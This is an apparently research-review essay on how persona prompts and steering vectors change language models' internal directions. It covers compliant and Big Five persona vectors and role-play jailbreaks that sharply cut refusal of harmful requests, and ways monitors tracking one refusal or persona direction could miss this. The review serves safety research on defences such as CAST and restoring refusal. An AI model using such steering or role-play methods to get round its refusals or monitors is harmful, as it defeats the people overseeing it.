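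The researchers' baseline accounts for any remaining similarity between the personas' preferences. If the assistant's probe simply predicted what the assistant would prefer, whoever was speaking, its predictions would have a correlation of about −0.15 with the sadist's utilities, the same as the assistant's own utilities do. The actual correlation was +0.24. In Gemma, the researchers trained a probe on each of the seven personas and tested it on the other six. All 42 combinations beat the baseline for their pair of personas, with an average correlation of about 0.44.

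The researchers steered Gemma at layer 23 by adding the assistant's preference vector to the tokens of one task and subtracting it from those of the other. At the largest strength, the added vector was 6% as long as the average activation. At that strength, the model picked a task about 5% of the time when the vector was subtracted from its tokens and about 95% of the time when it was added, averaged over the six prompted characters. A random direction of the same size had no effect in the default persona.

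The sadist persona chose the harmless task when the vector was added to that task's tokens. If the vector just made the model obey its persona prompt more strictly, adding it should have moved the sadist towards the harmful task, whichever task's tokens received it.

In open-ended conversation, the effect of the same steering vector depended on the persona. It raised a judge's rating of the sadist's evilness from 3.14 to 4.9 but left the assistant's at 1.02, near the bottom of the scale, so testing the vector only on the assistant would have given no sign that it could make a character crueller. Compliance with harmful requests rose from 0% to 95% under the sadist prompt, compared with 45% for the assistant at the same steering strength.

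### How much of the preference vector is shared

The conference abstract of *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* calls the preference representation "largely shared across personas". The full paper claims only that some preference information transfers, and its numbers fit that weaker claim better.

The probes were biased towards the personas they were trained on. Among pairs of prompted characters, a probe's predictions correlated at 0.67 with the utilities of the persona it was trained on, but at only 0.43 with those of the persona whose activations it was applied to. If a probe trained on the mathematician were applied to the slacker, its predictions would therefore typically match the mathematician's preferences more closely than the slacker's. The predictions do shift towards the new persona, but not enough to replace a new measurement.

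With the total fixed at 2,000 tasks, training the probe on four personas instead of one raised its average correlation on an unseen persona from 0.49 to 0.71. Part of the weakness therefore comes from fitting the probe to a single persona, and an operator could reduce it by training on several, even without knowing which persona the model will adopt.

Gilg and colleagues also removed the vector. Gemma's most frequent choice stayed the same for 98 to 99% of pairs, even when they removed it at the layer where steering was most effective. Removing random directions changed more choices, leaving 75 to 96% the same. So the vector can control a choice, but the model doesn't need it to make one. This differs from the refusal direction, whose removal stopped models from refusing. Gilg and colleagues suggest that many other directions also carry the information behind a choice.

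Qwen's preference vector predicted utilities slightly better than Gemma's, but steering with it changed the chance of choosing a task by only 0.06, compared with 0.94 for Gemma. Making the steering up to 40 times stronger did not produce an effect like Gemma's. The 0.06 estimate is noisy because this was a pilot with ten pairs of tasks, but an effect as large as Gemma's would very likely have shown up.

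Transfer also failed when the researchers fine-tuned Qwen into a sadist. The default assistant's probe correlated at −0.10 with the sadist's utilities, and the sadist's probe at +0.05 with the assistant's. But a probe from the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B chat model beat the baseline on all 11 fine-tuned versions of that model, at least when the researchers picked the best layer for each, so the Qwen result doesn't establish that fine-tuned personas differ from prompted ones. The full test of prompted personas used Gemma, so the Qwen failure could come from the model, the fine-tuning or both.

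### Empathy changes outside the empathy directions

In *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial*, Ha, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model's activations move along the directions that steer empathy when a persona prompt makes the model more or less empathetic.

The researchers used an existing scheme that divides supportive replies into emotional reactions ("that sounds awful"), interpretations of the person's situation, and explorations, which invite the person to say more. A classifier scores each component from 0 to 2. For each component, they computed a difference-in-means vector from 100 replies with it and 100 without it, in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B.

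At layer 15, adding each vector raised the corresponding score in all three models, but usually changed the other scores as well. In Llama, for example, the exploration vector raised the exploration score by 0.57 and lowered the emotional score by 0.225. One possible reason is that a question takes up space the model would otherwise use for sympathy.

The persona prompts were short, such as "You are a cynical person." The cynical persona lowered the emotional-reaction score the most in each model, by up to 0.74 points. But the cosine between the average activation and the emotional-reaction vector changed by at most 0.055 under any persona. Direct steering changed both the score and the cosine in Llama and Mistral, but it changed the cosine only weakly in Qwen, so the comparison is less useful for that model.

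The researchers then took the difference between each persona's average activation and that of a neutral "person" prompt, and calculated what fraction of its squared length lay in the space spanned by all three empathy vectors. The average was 2.6 to 3.1%, depending on the model.

The 3% is a share of the whole shift's squared length, so it doesn't mean that the three vectors account for only 3% of the change in empathy. A persona prompt also changes vocabulary, tone and subject matter, and there is no reason to expect most of those changes to lie along an empathy direction. Measured by length instead of squared length, the part of the shift inside the vectors' subspace is about 17% as long as the whole. A random three-dimensional subspace would capture about 0.07% of the squared length in a model with 4,096-dimensional activations, so 3% is small but far above that baseline.

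The weak movement along the emotional-reaction vector is more informative, since the scores moved a lot. However, the empathy vectors come from the last token of replies in a data set, whereas the persona measurements average over all tokens of replies the model wrote. Those replies also differ between personas, so the shift reflects both the persona and the text. Running the same replies under each prompt would separate the two.

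Ha and colleagues' result suggests that a single vector is a poor tool for undoing a persona's effect. It is not evidence that the empathy vectors rotated, because the team did not recompute them under each persona. In a small check on Llama, adding the emotional-reaction vector raised the score under three prompts that differed in the race they mentioned, but the scores for "black person" and "person" remained unequal.

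### Why these results can be compatible

The studies measured different things, and one model could produce all of their results.

| Study | What the researchers compared | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tan and colleagues | Old and recomputed vectors, by steering effect | Mostly good transfer, with clear failures |
| *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* | Trait vectors recomputed under each persona | Materially different vectors |
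| Gilg and colleagues | One persona's preference vector applied to others | Partial prediction, strong steering in Gemma |
| Ha and colleagues | The shift caused by a persona and the empathy vectors | Little overlap |

In a toy model, an activation has three entries, and the behaviour score is their sum under every persona. Suppose examples with and without the trait differ in the first entry for the default persona and in the second for a villain. The two difference-in-means vectors are then perpendicular but steer equally well under both personas. If the villain prompt also adds 5 to the third entry, it changes the behaviour a great deal without moving the activation along either vector.

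In the preference study, the weights of the seven probes had an average cosine of only 0.09, and the highest for any pair was 0.31, even though the probes transferred between personas. From the cosines alone, a reader could reasonably have concluded that each persona has its own preference direction.

The cosine between two probes can also be this low because it gives every direction the same weight, whereas the probes give similar scores if they agree along the directions in which activations vary most. Suppose an activation has three entries that vary independently with variances 100, 1 and 1, and take the probes w₁ = (0.2, 0.98, 0) and w₂ = (0.2, 0, 0.98). Their cosine is 0.04. The covariance of their scores is 100 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 4, and each score has a variance of about 4.96, so the scores correlate at about 0.81. Gilg and colleagues make the same point in words, and they treat transfer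 as better evidence of sharing than the cosine.

This also makes it risky to compare a cosine between probes with one between difference-in-means vectors. Ridge regression, the method used for the preference probes, gives

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹c

where c is the covariance between the activations and the labels, Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, λ sets how strongly the method penalises large weights, and I is the identity matrix. For yes/no labels, c points along the difference in means. A persona prompt that changes only Σ, for example by making the model's style more variable, can rotate the probe while the difference in means stays exactly where it was.

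Whether a reversal counts as a success also depends on the concept being measured. In the preference study, the labels follow the active persona, so the reversal for the sadist is a success, but it would be a failure for a truth probe. The preference vector reverses even on factual statements. In Gemma, it scored true statements 1.9 standard deviations above false ones by default, and 1.84 below them when the prompt described a compulsive liar. This closely resembles the reversal in Lampinen and colleagues' long conversations. The two results could have the same cause if part of Lampinen and colleagues' factuality direction represents what the current character favours saying, but nobody has tested the two directions side by side.

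A preference probe that transfers perfectly across personas would give a villain's harmful plan a high score, because the villain likes it. A monitoring alarm designed to go off when the assistant dislikes a task would therefore miss the plan.

### Checking a low cosine before calling it rotation

Suppose a trait vector computed under a new persona has a cosine of 0.45 with the original. A researcher can't conclude that the persona rotated the direction without knowing what cosine to expect if the persona had no effect.

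Sampling noise alone can lower it. Split the examples for one persona into two halves, compute a vector from each, and take the cosine between them. This is the split-half reliability, r. In thousands of dimensions, the noise in one half is nearly perpendicular to the noise in the other and to the true vector, so r is roughly ‖v‖² / (‖v‖² + s²), where s² is the average squared length of the noise. For vectors from two personas A and B, computed from samples of that same size,

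observed cosine ≈ true cosine × √(r_A r_B)

If both vectors have a reliability of 0.5, an observed cosine of 0.45 corresponds to a true cosine of 0.9, so the angle between them is about 26 degrees rather than 63. Paraphrases of one question should stay in the same half, because splitting them makes the two halves share some noise and the vectors look more reliable than they are.

The closest thing to this in the preference study is a set of refits that each left out one source of tasks. Their cosines with the original vector were between 0.705 and 0.959. Each refit shared at least three quarters of the original training tasks, so vectors fit on two independent samples would probably agree less well. Still, the choice of tasks is unlikely to explain all of the gap between 0.705 and 0.09.

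The extraction method also has to stay the same across personas. In Apertus-8B, Moskvoretskii and colleagues computed vectors for the same traits from descriptions, dialogues and narration, and the cosines between vectors from different methods were below 0.5. A study that took its default vector from plain answers and its persona vector from in-character storytelling could find a similar difference even if the persona had no effect.

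Two random directions in Gemma's 5,376-dimensional activations typically have a cosine of about 0.014 in magnitude, so an average of 0.09 is low but probably not zero. However, random directions are a weak baseline, because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and vectors for unrelated concepts can share that structure. For example, the empathy vectors for interpretation and exploration had cosines between −0.45 and −0.53 in all three models. Better comparisons would be vectors from the same examples with shuffled labels, or vectors for other traits under the same persona. If the assertiveness vector under the new persona matches the default assertiveness vector no better than it matches the default humour vector, then the default assertiveness vector captures nothing specific to assertiveness under that persona.

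Neither baseline shows whether the old vector still steers. Testing this requires steering the model under the new persona with the old vector, the recomputed vector and a random vector, all of equal length. Relative steerability compares the first two, provided the recomputed vector has a clear effect. Tan and colleagues excluded cases with slopes below 0.25 because dividing by a number near zero mostly amplifies noise.

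The Apertus results show why the cosine can't replace this test. On description prompts, vectors from narration had an average steering effect of 23.0, compared with 25.9 for the description vectors. On narration prompts, vectors from dialogue had an effect of only 5.3, compared with 21.3 for the narration vectors. Both pairs have cosines below 0.5, but the ratios of these effects are 0.89 and 0.25. The effects varied a lot between prompts, so the exact ratios are uncertain.

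The choice of layer also matters. In Gemma, the preference probe predicted best at layer 32, while steering peaked at layer 23 and collapsed above layer 35. Even under the same persona, the vectors at early and late layers were nearly perpendicular. Researchers who compare personas at the layer where a probe predicts best may therefore be measuring the rotation of a vector that has little influence on behaviour at that layer. They should compare the vectors at the layer where they intend to steer, and choose that layer and the steering strength before looking at the results for the new persona.

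## Persona directions that weaken refusal

The preference vector in Gemma made the model comply with harmful requests, although nobody had designed it to affect refusal. Several papers from 2026 study this kind of side effect by adding a vector for a character or trait and counting how often the model still refuses. If a persona vector can stop refusals while the refusal direction stays intact, a monitor that tracks only the refusal direction may miss the failure.

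### A compliant persona in Llama and Qwen

In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) computed a difference-in-means vector for a "compliant" persona, one that answers every question fully and directly. They added it at layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B and sent each model 313 harmful requests. Llama's refusal rate fell from 97.4% to 1.6%, and Qwen's fell from 69.0% to 31.9%.

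Zhong and Li argue that the persona vector can't work by simply cancelling the refusal direction, because the two are far from opposite. Their cosine is −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen, or angles of about 100 and 106 degrees. But a cosine doesn't depend on length. In Llama, the added vector has a component against refusal that is 18% as long as the vector itself. If the vector is about 5.6 times as long as the model's refusal signal, that component cancels the whole signal. They don't report the signal's length, so cancellation remains possible. Removing the component along the refusal direction before adding the vector would test this.

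The instructions for the opposite pole were to withhold information and refuse, so the vector, a difference in means, partly contrasts refusing with not refusing. It is unclear how much of the result depends on other features of the persona.

Both vectors are also nearly perpendicular to the Assistant Axis, which points from the average of many role-played characters to the default persona. The compliant vector's cosines with the axis are 0.10 and 0.13, so it points slightly towards the default assistant. An alarm for drift away from that persona would therefore probably not be triggered by the edit at layer 20.

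### What removing the persona vector shows

Zhong and Li's main claim is that the model still computes that it should refuse, but the persona determines whether the later layers express that refusal. Their main evidence comes from adding the persona vector at layer 20 and then projecting it out at a single layer.

| Intervention | Llama refusals | Qwen refusals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 97.4% | 69.0% |
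| Persona vector added at layer 20 | 1.6% | 31.9% |
| Added, with projection removal at layer 18 | 1.9% | 28.1% |
| Added, with projection removal at layer 20 | 96.8% | 67.1% |
| Added, with projection removal at layer 22 | 85.9% | 75.7% |
| Added, with projection removal at layer 24 | 49.8% | 38.3% |
| Added, with a random direction removed at layer 22 | 1.6% | 32.3% |

The paper emphasises the recovery at layer 20, but this result is close to guaranteed. The removal happens immediately after the addition, so for a persona direction v of length 1,

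(h + αv) − ⟨h + αv, v⟩v = h − ⟨h,v⟩v

The steering strength α drops out, so the later layers receive the unsteered activation minus whatever component it already had along v. The 96.8% result therefore shows that Llama doesn't need that component to refuse, but it doesn't show how the added vector suppressed refusal. Removal at layer 18 could not cancel the addition, because it happens two layers earlier.

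Removal at layers 22 and 24 is more informative because some later layers have already used the added vector by then and may have written its effects along other directions, which removal doesn't affect. In Llama, removal restores 88% of the lost refusals at layer 22 and 50% at layer 24. The damage therefore accumulates over several layers, and most of it depends on the vector still being present after layer 22. In Qwen, removal restores all of the lost refusals at layer 22 but only 17% at layer 24.

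Almost any vector that suppresses refusal when added at layer 20 could produce a similar pattern, because removing a vector soon after adding it leaves it fewer layers to affect. The supposed window at layers 20 to 22 also starts where the researchers added the vector. To test whether these layers are special, they could add the vector at layer 10 and remove it at each later layer in turn.

The word "downstream" has the same problem. An edit at layer 20 can't change what earlier layers compute from the prompt, so if those layers have already computed refusal, the edit can only act afterwards. A persona from a system prompt can affect every layer, so its effect on refusal could begin much earlier.

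The random-direction control is weak too. The cosine between the random direction and the persona vector was below 0.03 in magnitude, so the control removed a component at most 3% as long as the added vector. This shows that not every projection at layer 22 restores refusal, but a better control would remove another trait direction with a large component in the steered activations. The control also ran only at layer 22, so its result should be compared with 85.9%, not 96.8%.

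### Adding refusal back

In another test, Zhong and Li combined the persona vector with the refusal direction. Adding the refusal direction at layer 14, before the persona vector, left Llama's refusal rate at 2.6%. Adding it at layer 22 raised the rate to 42.8%, and at layers 22 and 24 to 65.5%. Qwen's rate was 23.0% with the early addition and about 70% with either later addition. Zhong and Li conclude that the persona suppresses refusal after the model has computed it.

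Adding the refusal direction early seems to cause its own problem in Llama. With the persona vector removed at layer 22, Llama refused 85.9% of requests, but also adding the refusal direction at layer 14 reduced this to 31.9%, even though that direction is meant to cause refusal. Zhong and Li acknowledge that early addition may introduce a separate failure, and they base their main claim on the persona removals instead. They had checked that the refusal vector could induce refusals on harmless requests, but none of the 11 conditions on harmful requests adds it without the persona vector.

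That missing condition also matters for the idea of a gate. Suppose the persona vector subtracts a fixed amount from the log-odds of refusal and the refusal vector adds a fixed amount. Late addition would then restore some refusals even though neither vector affects how the later layers respond to the other. A gate requires an interaction:

interaction = [B(both) − B(persona)] − [B(refusal) − B(neither)]

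B is the log-odds of refusal under each combination of added vectors. If the persona gates the refusal signal, adding the refusal vector should have less effect when the persona vector is also added, which makes the interaction negative.

Estimated roughly from the overall rates, the persona vector lowers Llama's log-odds of refusal by about 7.7, and late refusal addition at layer 22 raises them by about 3.8. If the effects add, the refusal vector alone would raise the refusal rate from 97.4% to about 99.9%. With 313 requests, this increase would be hard to distinguish from a smaller one. A gate would be easier to detect on requests that the model refuses about half the time.

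### The judges disagree

Zhong and Li were right to report several measures of harm, because the measures give different results for the same answers. They detect refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot". An answer without such a phrase counts as a bypass if either of two classifiers, Llama Guard or StrongREJECT, rates it harmful enough. They class the remaining answers as "degenerate" and describe them as typically incoherent or off-topic.

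With the persona vector added, 42.2% of Llama's answers were bypasses and 56.2% were classed as degenerate. The degenerate class doesn't measure coherence, although the paper in places treats the 56% as incoherent text. Even without steering, 25.9% of Qwen's answers fell into this class. With the persona vector added, all 50 answers to harmless questions stayed coherent in both models. Some of the degenerate answers may be incoherent, and others may be evasions or refusals that the phrase search missed.

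The judges' results differ most when the researchers add the refusal direction early in Llama. Llama Guard marks 98.1% of the answers unsafe, while the average StrongREJECT score is 0.008 out of 1. A separate judge for usable harmful detail gives an average of 0.01 out of 3. Llama Guard's input includes the request as well as the answer, so it may be flagging a harmful topic even when the answer has no useful content. The reported bypass rate of 95.8% is not good evidence that Llama gave useful help with that share of the requests.

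StrongREJECT also gives odd results on Qwen. Its average score is 0.207 with the persona vector alone but 0.054 when the researchers also remove a random direction. Removing a random direction should have little effect, and it barely changes the refusal rate or Llama Guard's verdicts. The drop in refusals in both models is therefore a more reliable result than any single estimate of how much harmful help they gave.

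### A conscientious persona that is safe only when prompted

Vectors for general personality traits don't have refusals built into them, as the compliant vector does. In *Persona Non Grata*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) used the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They defined 25 personas by high, moderate or low levels of each trait, and gave them to models through a system prompt, example conversations or steering. The steering vector for a persona is the sum of its trait vectors, with a minus sign for low traits. Llama Guard judged the answers to about 380 harmful requests.

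Earlier research on personas and refusal mostly relied on prompts. In 2024, Ghandeharioun and colleagues studied *user* personas, meaning the kind of person the model is talking to. Li, Yang and colleagues credit them with mechanistic evidence for prompting on one model. *Persona Non Grata* instead compares the same model personas across methods.

Prompting Llama-3.1-8B with the "conscientious cooperator" persona, which is organised, thorough, kind and sympathetic, produced an attack success rate of 0.037, close to the neutral persona's 0.033. Steering the model towards the same persona produced a rate of 0.818, the highest of all the steered personas. For the careless persona with low conscientiousness, the rate was lower with steering (0.295) than with prompting (0.414).

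Li, Yang and colleagues explain this by the angle between each trait vector and the refusal direction. The conscientiousness vector points away from the refusal direction the most, and only the neuroticism vector points towards it. The table compares the cosines of these angles with the attack success rates for personas with one extreme trait. The cosines are averages over layers 8 to 15, where the steering took place.

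| Trait | Cosine with refusal | Steered high | Steered low | Average of the two | Half the difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Openness | −0.12 | 0.810 | 0.407 | 0.61 | +0.20 |
| Conscientiousness | −0.17 | 0.772 | 0.295 | 0.53 | +0.24 |
| Extraversion | −0.06 | 0.480 | 0.625 | 0.55 | −0.07 |
| Agreeableness | −0.16 | 0.723 | 0.453 | 0.59 | +0.14 |
| Neuroticism | +0.07 | 0.087 | 0.625 | 0.36 | −0.27 |

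For all five traits, steering towards the trait and steering away from it both raised the attack success rate above the neutral 0.033, usually by a lot. To first order, the two should have opposite effects, so one of them should have left the rate at or below 0.033. The half-differences tend to be larger for traits that point further away from refusal (their rank correlation with the cosines is −0.9, on only five traits). Alignment with refusal therefore helps predict which end of a trait is more dangerous, but it doesn't explain why the averages are so high.

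A likely reason is that strong steering in any direction disrupts refusal. Steering moved Llama's activations three to five times as far as prompting did, and the paper reports no control with random vectors of equal length. The average rate across all steered personas was 0.618, so the cooperator's 0.818 is high but not isolated. The cooperator's vector is also the sum of two trait vectors with a cosine of about 0.44, which makes it roughly 1.7 times as long as a single-trait vector. But length can't fully explain the result, because the "Dark Triad" persona combines five vectors and reached only 0.662.

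Li, Yang and colleagues tested whether the result came from excessive steering. With much weaker steering, the average attack success rate over five personas fell to 0.113, but the personas that were safest when prompted still tended to be the most dangerous when steered. The cooperator scored at least as high as the careless persona at every strength. This is good evidence that the vectors' directions matter.

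They also looked for a steering strength that expressed each personality about as strongly as the prompt did on harmless questions. The strength they had already used was the best match overall. But the cooperator, the persona at issue, had the worst match of the three personas compared, so its comparison is less well controlled than the overall match suggests.

The reversal recurred in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a model trained to reason step by step, where the steered cooperator's rate was 0.600, compared with 0.288 for the neutral condition. In Qwen3.5-9B, the cooperator's rate rose from 0.075 when prompted to 0.235 when steered, but another persona reached 0.445. QwQ-32B, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma-3-27B showed no clear reversal.

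In Gemma, every steered persona scored between 0.095 and 0.117, while the neutral prompted persona scored 0.107. Li, Yang and colleagues suggest that Gemma's safety mechanisms resist this kind of steering. An equally simple explanation is that the steering was too weak to have an effect. Li, Yang and colleagues gave every trait vector the same length across the four models in the main comparison, but typical activation sizes can vary greatly between models. In Zhong and Li's experiment, for example, the unscaled compliant vector was about seven times as long in Qwen as in Llama. The check on how strongly steering expressed a personality covered only Llama, so Gemma needs the same check before anyone relies on its apparent robustness.

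### Ordinary steering vectors

Steering towards harmless-looking targets other than personality can also affect refusal. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) tested vectors for behaviours such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness in Llama-2-7B, Gemma-7B and four Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Depending on the vector and the attack, steering raised the attack success rate by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, steering towards self-awareness raised the rate from 4% to 42% on requests with no attack wording.

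They then measured how well a vector's cosine with the refusal direction predicted its effect on safety. For requests with one simple attack template, the correlation was between −0.92 and −0.95 in five of the six models. It was only 0.15 in the smallest Qwen, where the vectors had little effect on attack success. In the five larger models, attack success rose with vectors that pointed away from refusal and fell with vectors that pointed towards it.

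The outcome in that correlation was the difference between strong positive and strong negative steering. Taking the difference cancels any damage that both signs cause, and this shared damage was the larger part of the effect in Llama-3.1-8B's trait results. A vector that weakened refusal equally in both directions would therefore look harmless.

Li, Fastowski and colleagues also ran the kind of test missing from Zhong and Li's paper, deleting each steering vector's component along the refusal direction before adding the vector to the model. The average absolute change in attack success typically shrank by only 15 to 25%. The overlap with refusal therefore predicts most of the variation between vectors but directly causes only a small part of the change in attack success.

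Those two results are compatible if vectors that oppose this refusal direction also tend to oppose other directions involved in safety. The cosine would then be a good indicator of the whole effect, but removing one component would leave the rest. Another explanation in the paper is that later layers recreate the deleted component. In either case, a low cosine with a single refusal direction is poor evidence that a persona vector is safe to add.

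### Removing the part responsible

Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, searched for a better direction to remove. Their method, CAST, learns a direction u of length 1 and replaces the steering vector v with

v* = v − ⟨v,u⟩u, rescaled to the original length of v

The choice of u has three aims. On harmful requests, the steered model should give words typical of refusals at least as much probability as the unsteered model does. On prompts related to the steered behaviour, its output should stay close to what the original vector produces. On harmless requests, it should not refuse more often. The optimisation treats refusal of harmful requests as the goal and the other two aims as constraints, and it increases the weight on a constraint whenever the current u violates it.

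The researchers tested vectors for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), power-seeking and self-awareness. The table gives attack success averaged over the three behaviours and seven attack conditions, with the worst single combination in brackets.

| Condition | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No steering | 24.5% (43.5%) | 9.0% (20.6%) | 1.5% (4.7%) |
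| Original vector | 35.0% (63.5%) | 26.8% (59.5%) | 12.5% (51.2%) |
| Refusal component removed | 33.6% (61.4%) | 18.8% (35.9%) | 10.8% (51.4%) |
| CAST | 15.7% (29.5%) | 7.5% (20.3%) | 2.3% (8.3%) |

CAST did much better than removing the standard refusal component and kept most of the intended behaviour. Its average steering effect was 105% of the original vectors' effect in Qwen2.5-7B, 88% in Qwen2.5-14B and 113% in Llama. The improvement also held on three automated attacks that were not used to choose u. False refusals barely changed on ordinary requests. On harmless requests that sound dangerous, Llama's false refusal rate under positive steering was 2.6 to 4.2 percentage points higher with CAST than with the original vectors, which was close to the unsteered rate.

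Dropping both constraints for the corrigibility vector in Llama reduced attack success slightly below the unsteered rate but raised false refusals by about 50 percentage points. In a test on Qwen2.5-7B, removing two directions instead of one lowered attack success by only another 1.9 points and cut the intended effect by more than half.

Li and Kasneci conclude that the harmful part of a steering vector is largely separable from the useful part. The results support this in practice, since a different vector can produce a similar behaviour with less damage to safety. They don't show that CAST only removes something harmful, because attack success in both Qwen models fell below the unsteered rate, so the edited vector must itself make attacks fail. The safety objective also rewards refusal above the original level.

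This extra protection appears under both positive and negative steering. Against a role-play attack on Qwen2.5-7B, for example, the edited vectors lowered attack success by 11.2 percentage points in one direction and 28.8 in the other, compared with no steering. A first-order effect would reverse when the steering sign is reversed. The optimisation used both signs, so it may have found a vector that disrupts these attacks in either direction, but the experiments don't show how.

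Llama again differed from Qwen. Before the CAST correction, both positive and negative steering made Llama less safe under several attacks, as in the personality experiment on the same model. CAST removed most of this loss of safety in both directions, so a learned correction can help even where the sign of the cosine with refusal is a poor guide to how steering affects safety.

The role-play attack was one of the templates used to choose u, so its result is weak evidence of how u would work under new personas. An operator could test this by choosing u under the default persona, then measuring both safety and the intended behaviour under characters left out of the optimisation. The compliant persona would be a harder case because its vector is meant to make the model answer every request, and preserving that effect on harmful requests would conflict with restoring refusal.

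## Role-play attacks and the steps between recognising harm and refusing

A role-play attack assigns the model a role and makes a harmful request within it. A model that would refuse the plain request often answers it in character. The role can affect every layer, unlike a vector added at one layer. The model might fail to recognise that the request is harmful, or it might recognise the harm and answer anyway. A monitor that reads harm from the activations would work only in the second case.

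### Harm and refusal at different tokens

In a chat model's input, a few fixed tokens after the user's message mark the start of the reply. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that activations cluster by whether the request is harmful when measured at the request, and by whether the model refuses when measured at the fixed tokens. Leaving out the fixed tokens lowered the refusal rate on harmful requests from 96.0% to 58.9% in Llama-3-8B and from 98.0% to 81.3% in Qwen2-7B. Steering with a harmfulness direction and steering with a refusal direction also had opposite effects on a task designed to tell them apart.

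If refusal takes two steps, an attack could interfere with either one. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *HARC* that some classes of attack suppress the harmfulness direction and others suppress the refusal direction, before the model generates any tokens. Their defence fine-tunes the model to couple the two directions in both the prompt and the reply.

### A harmful request and its harmless counterpart

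Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) examined role-play in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*. They took 920 harmful requests from two safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, and wrote a harmless counterpart for each by hand, with the same topic, grammatical form and requested output. They presented each version both on its own and inside a role-play text, which gives four prompts per pair. Any shift that the role-play text causes equally in both versions cancels out in the difference between their means.

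The researchers tested four role-play texts on four open-weight models: Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B. The models refused 41.0% to 99.4% of harmful requests without role-play, depending on the model and benchmark, and 0% to 10.4% with it, averaged over the texts. The researchers ran every model locally and did not attack any deployed service, so these rates are not estimates for current frontier systems.

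Chowdhury and colleagues analyse activations only for pairs in which the model refused the harmful request when it was asked without role-play. If the model answers the plain request, role-play has no refusal to reverse, and including the pair would make the comparison less clear. They split the remaining pairs into reversed refusals, where the model stopped refusing under role-play, and retained refusals, where it still refused. The same role-play text can lead to either outcome, so the text alone can't explain a difference between the two groups.

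The groups are very uneven in size. With one of the texts, Llama lost 453 refusals on AdvBench and retained four, and Qwen3 retained none with any text. The labels are also rough, because for three of the models they come from a search for typical refusal phrases. That search counted refusals for 52.7% of Gemma's plain AdvBench requests, while a language-model judge counted 98.8% in a separate run on about half of those requests. The search probably missed many of Gemma's refusals and so left those pairs out of the analysis.

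For each group, the researchers computed a contrast, the mean activation on harmful requests minus the mean on harmless ones. They did this at two places, the tokens of the request and the fixed tokens that open the reply. If r is the contrast for plain prompts and d the contrast under role-play, the score is

score = ⟨d,r⟩ / ⟨r,r⟩

A score of 1 means the contrast is as strong along its original direction as it was without role-play, and 0 means none of the contrast remains along that direction.

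### The contrast fades before the reply begins

The table gives the scores on AdvBench, averaged over the last quarter of the layers.

| Model | Request, refusal reversed | Request, refusal retained | Reply start, refusal reversed | Reply start, refusal retained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.803 | 0.834 | 0.141 | 0.297 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.802 | 0.739 | 0.114 | 0.263 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.746 | 0.735 | 0.094 | 0.303 |
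| Qwen3-14B | 0.756 | – | 0.067 | – |

The score at the request is about the same whether or not the model goes on to refuse. It is much lower at the start of the reply, and lowest where role-play reversed the refusal. The pattern is the same on HarmBench. Chowdhury and colleagues call this safety-relay attenuation. The "relay" is the proposed link that carries information about harm from the request to the decision to refuse.

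The gap between the two groups remained when the researchers used a single reference contrast, computed from separate requests, and left out the smallest groups. But most of the fall occurs even when the model keeps refusing. In Llama, the score at the start of the reply drops from 1 to about 0.3 in the retained group and to 0.14 in the reversed group. Llama can evidently refuse with less than a third of its usual contrast, so a low score by itself doesn't show that an attack has worked.

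A low score can come from a shorter contrast, a rotated one or both. In Llama's reversed group, the contrast at the start of the reply had 29% of its plain length and a cosine of 0.47 with its plain direction (an angle of 62 degrees). At the request, it kept 99% of its length and had a cosine of 0.81. Shortening tracked the loss of refusal more consistently than rotation did. The contrast was shorter for reversed refusals than for retained ones in all 20 combinations of model, benchmark and role-play text that had both groups, but its cosine was lower in only 13.

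This weakening differs from rotation, crossing and a changed readout. Recomputing the direction under role-play would only partly fix it, because even a perfectly re-aimed direction in Llama would capture only 29% of the original contrast, compared with 14% for the old direction. A probe might perform better than these percentages suggest if the variation between requests also shrank, but the averages don't measure that variation.

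It is less clear that the contrast at the request measures recognition of harm. The harmful and harmless versions contain different words, so some of the contrast may reflect typical vocabulary. A token's activation depends only on the text up to that token, so nothing the role-play adds after the request can affect the request's activations. The architecture therefore guarantees part of the high score at the request. But the role and most of the framing come before the request and could have changed the score.

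The score also doesn't show whether the harmful prompts moved towards the harmless ones or the other way round. Refusal rates suggest that the harmful prompts moved. If the harmless prompts had moved towards the harmful ones along a direction that causes refusal, models should have refused more harmless requests, but the three models with data on this refused at most 2.2% of them under role-play.

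In the Llama and Qwen models, the plain prompts had a short system prompt and the role-play prompts had none, which could also have affected the results. Arditi and colleagues had already found that a system prompt can change how well an intervention on refusal works. But Gemma shows the same pattern with no system prompt in either condition, so the missing system prompt is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

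### Editing activations to restore refusal

To test whether the weaker contrast affects behaviour, Chowdhury and colleagues added the missing part, r − d, to the activations at the start of the reply. With the best layer and strength for each role-play text, Llama again refused 100% of the harmful requests in its reversed groups. The best results for Gemma and Qwen2.5 ranged from 71% to 100%. On AdvBench, Qwen3's refusal rate rose by 99.2 percentage points for one text but only 0.2 for another.

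Chowdhury and colleagues also ran the opposite test, removing the component along r from plain harmful prompts, and up to 96.8% of the answers were no longer refusals. The strongest results came from subtracting two to three times the component. Subtracting it twice reverses its sign, so these results show that reversing the component stops refusal, but not that the model needs the component to refuse. Both tests also used the same requests to build the directions and to measure their effects, and the researchers treat them as exploratory.

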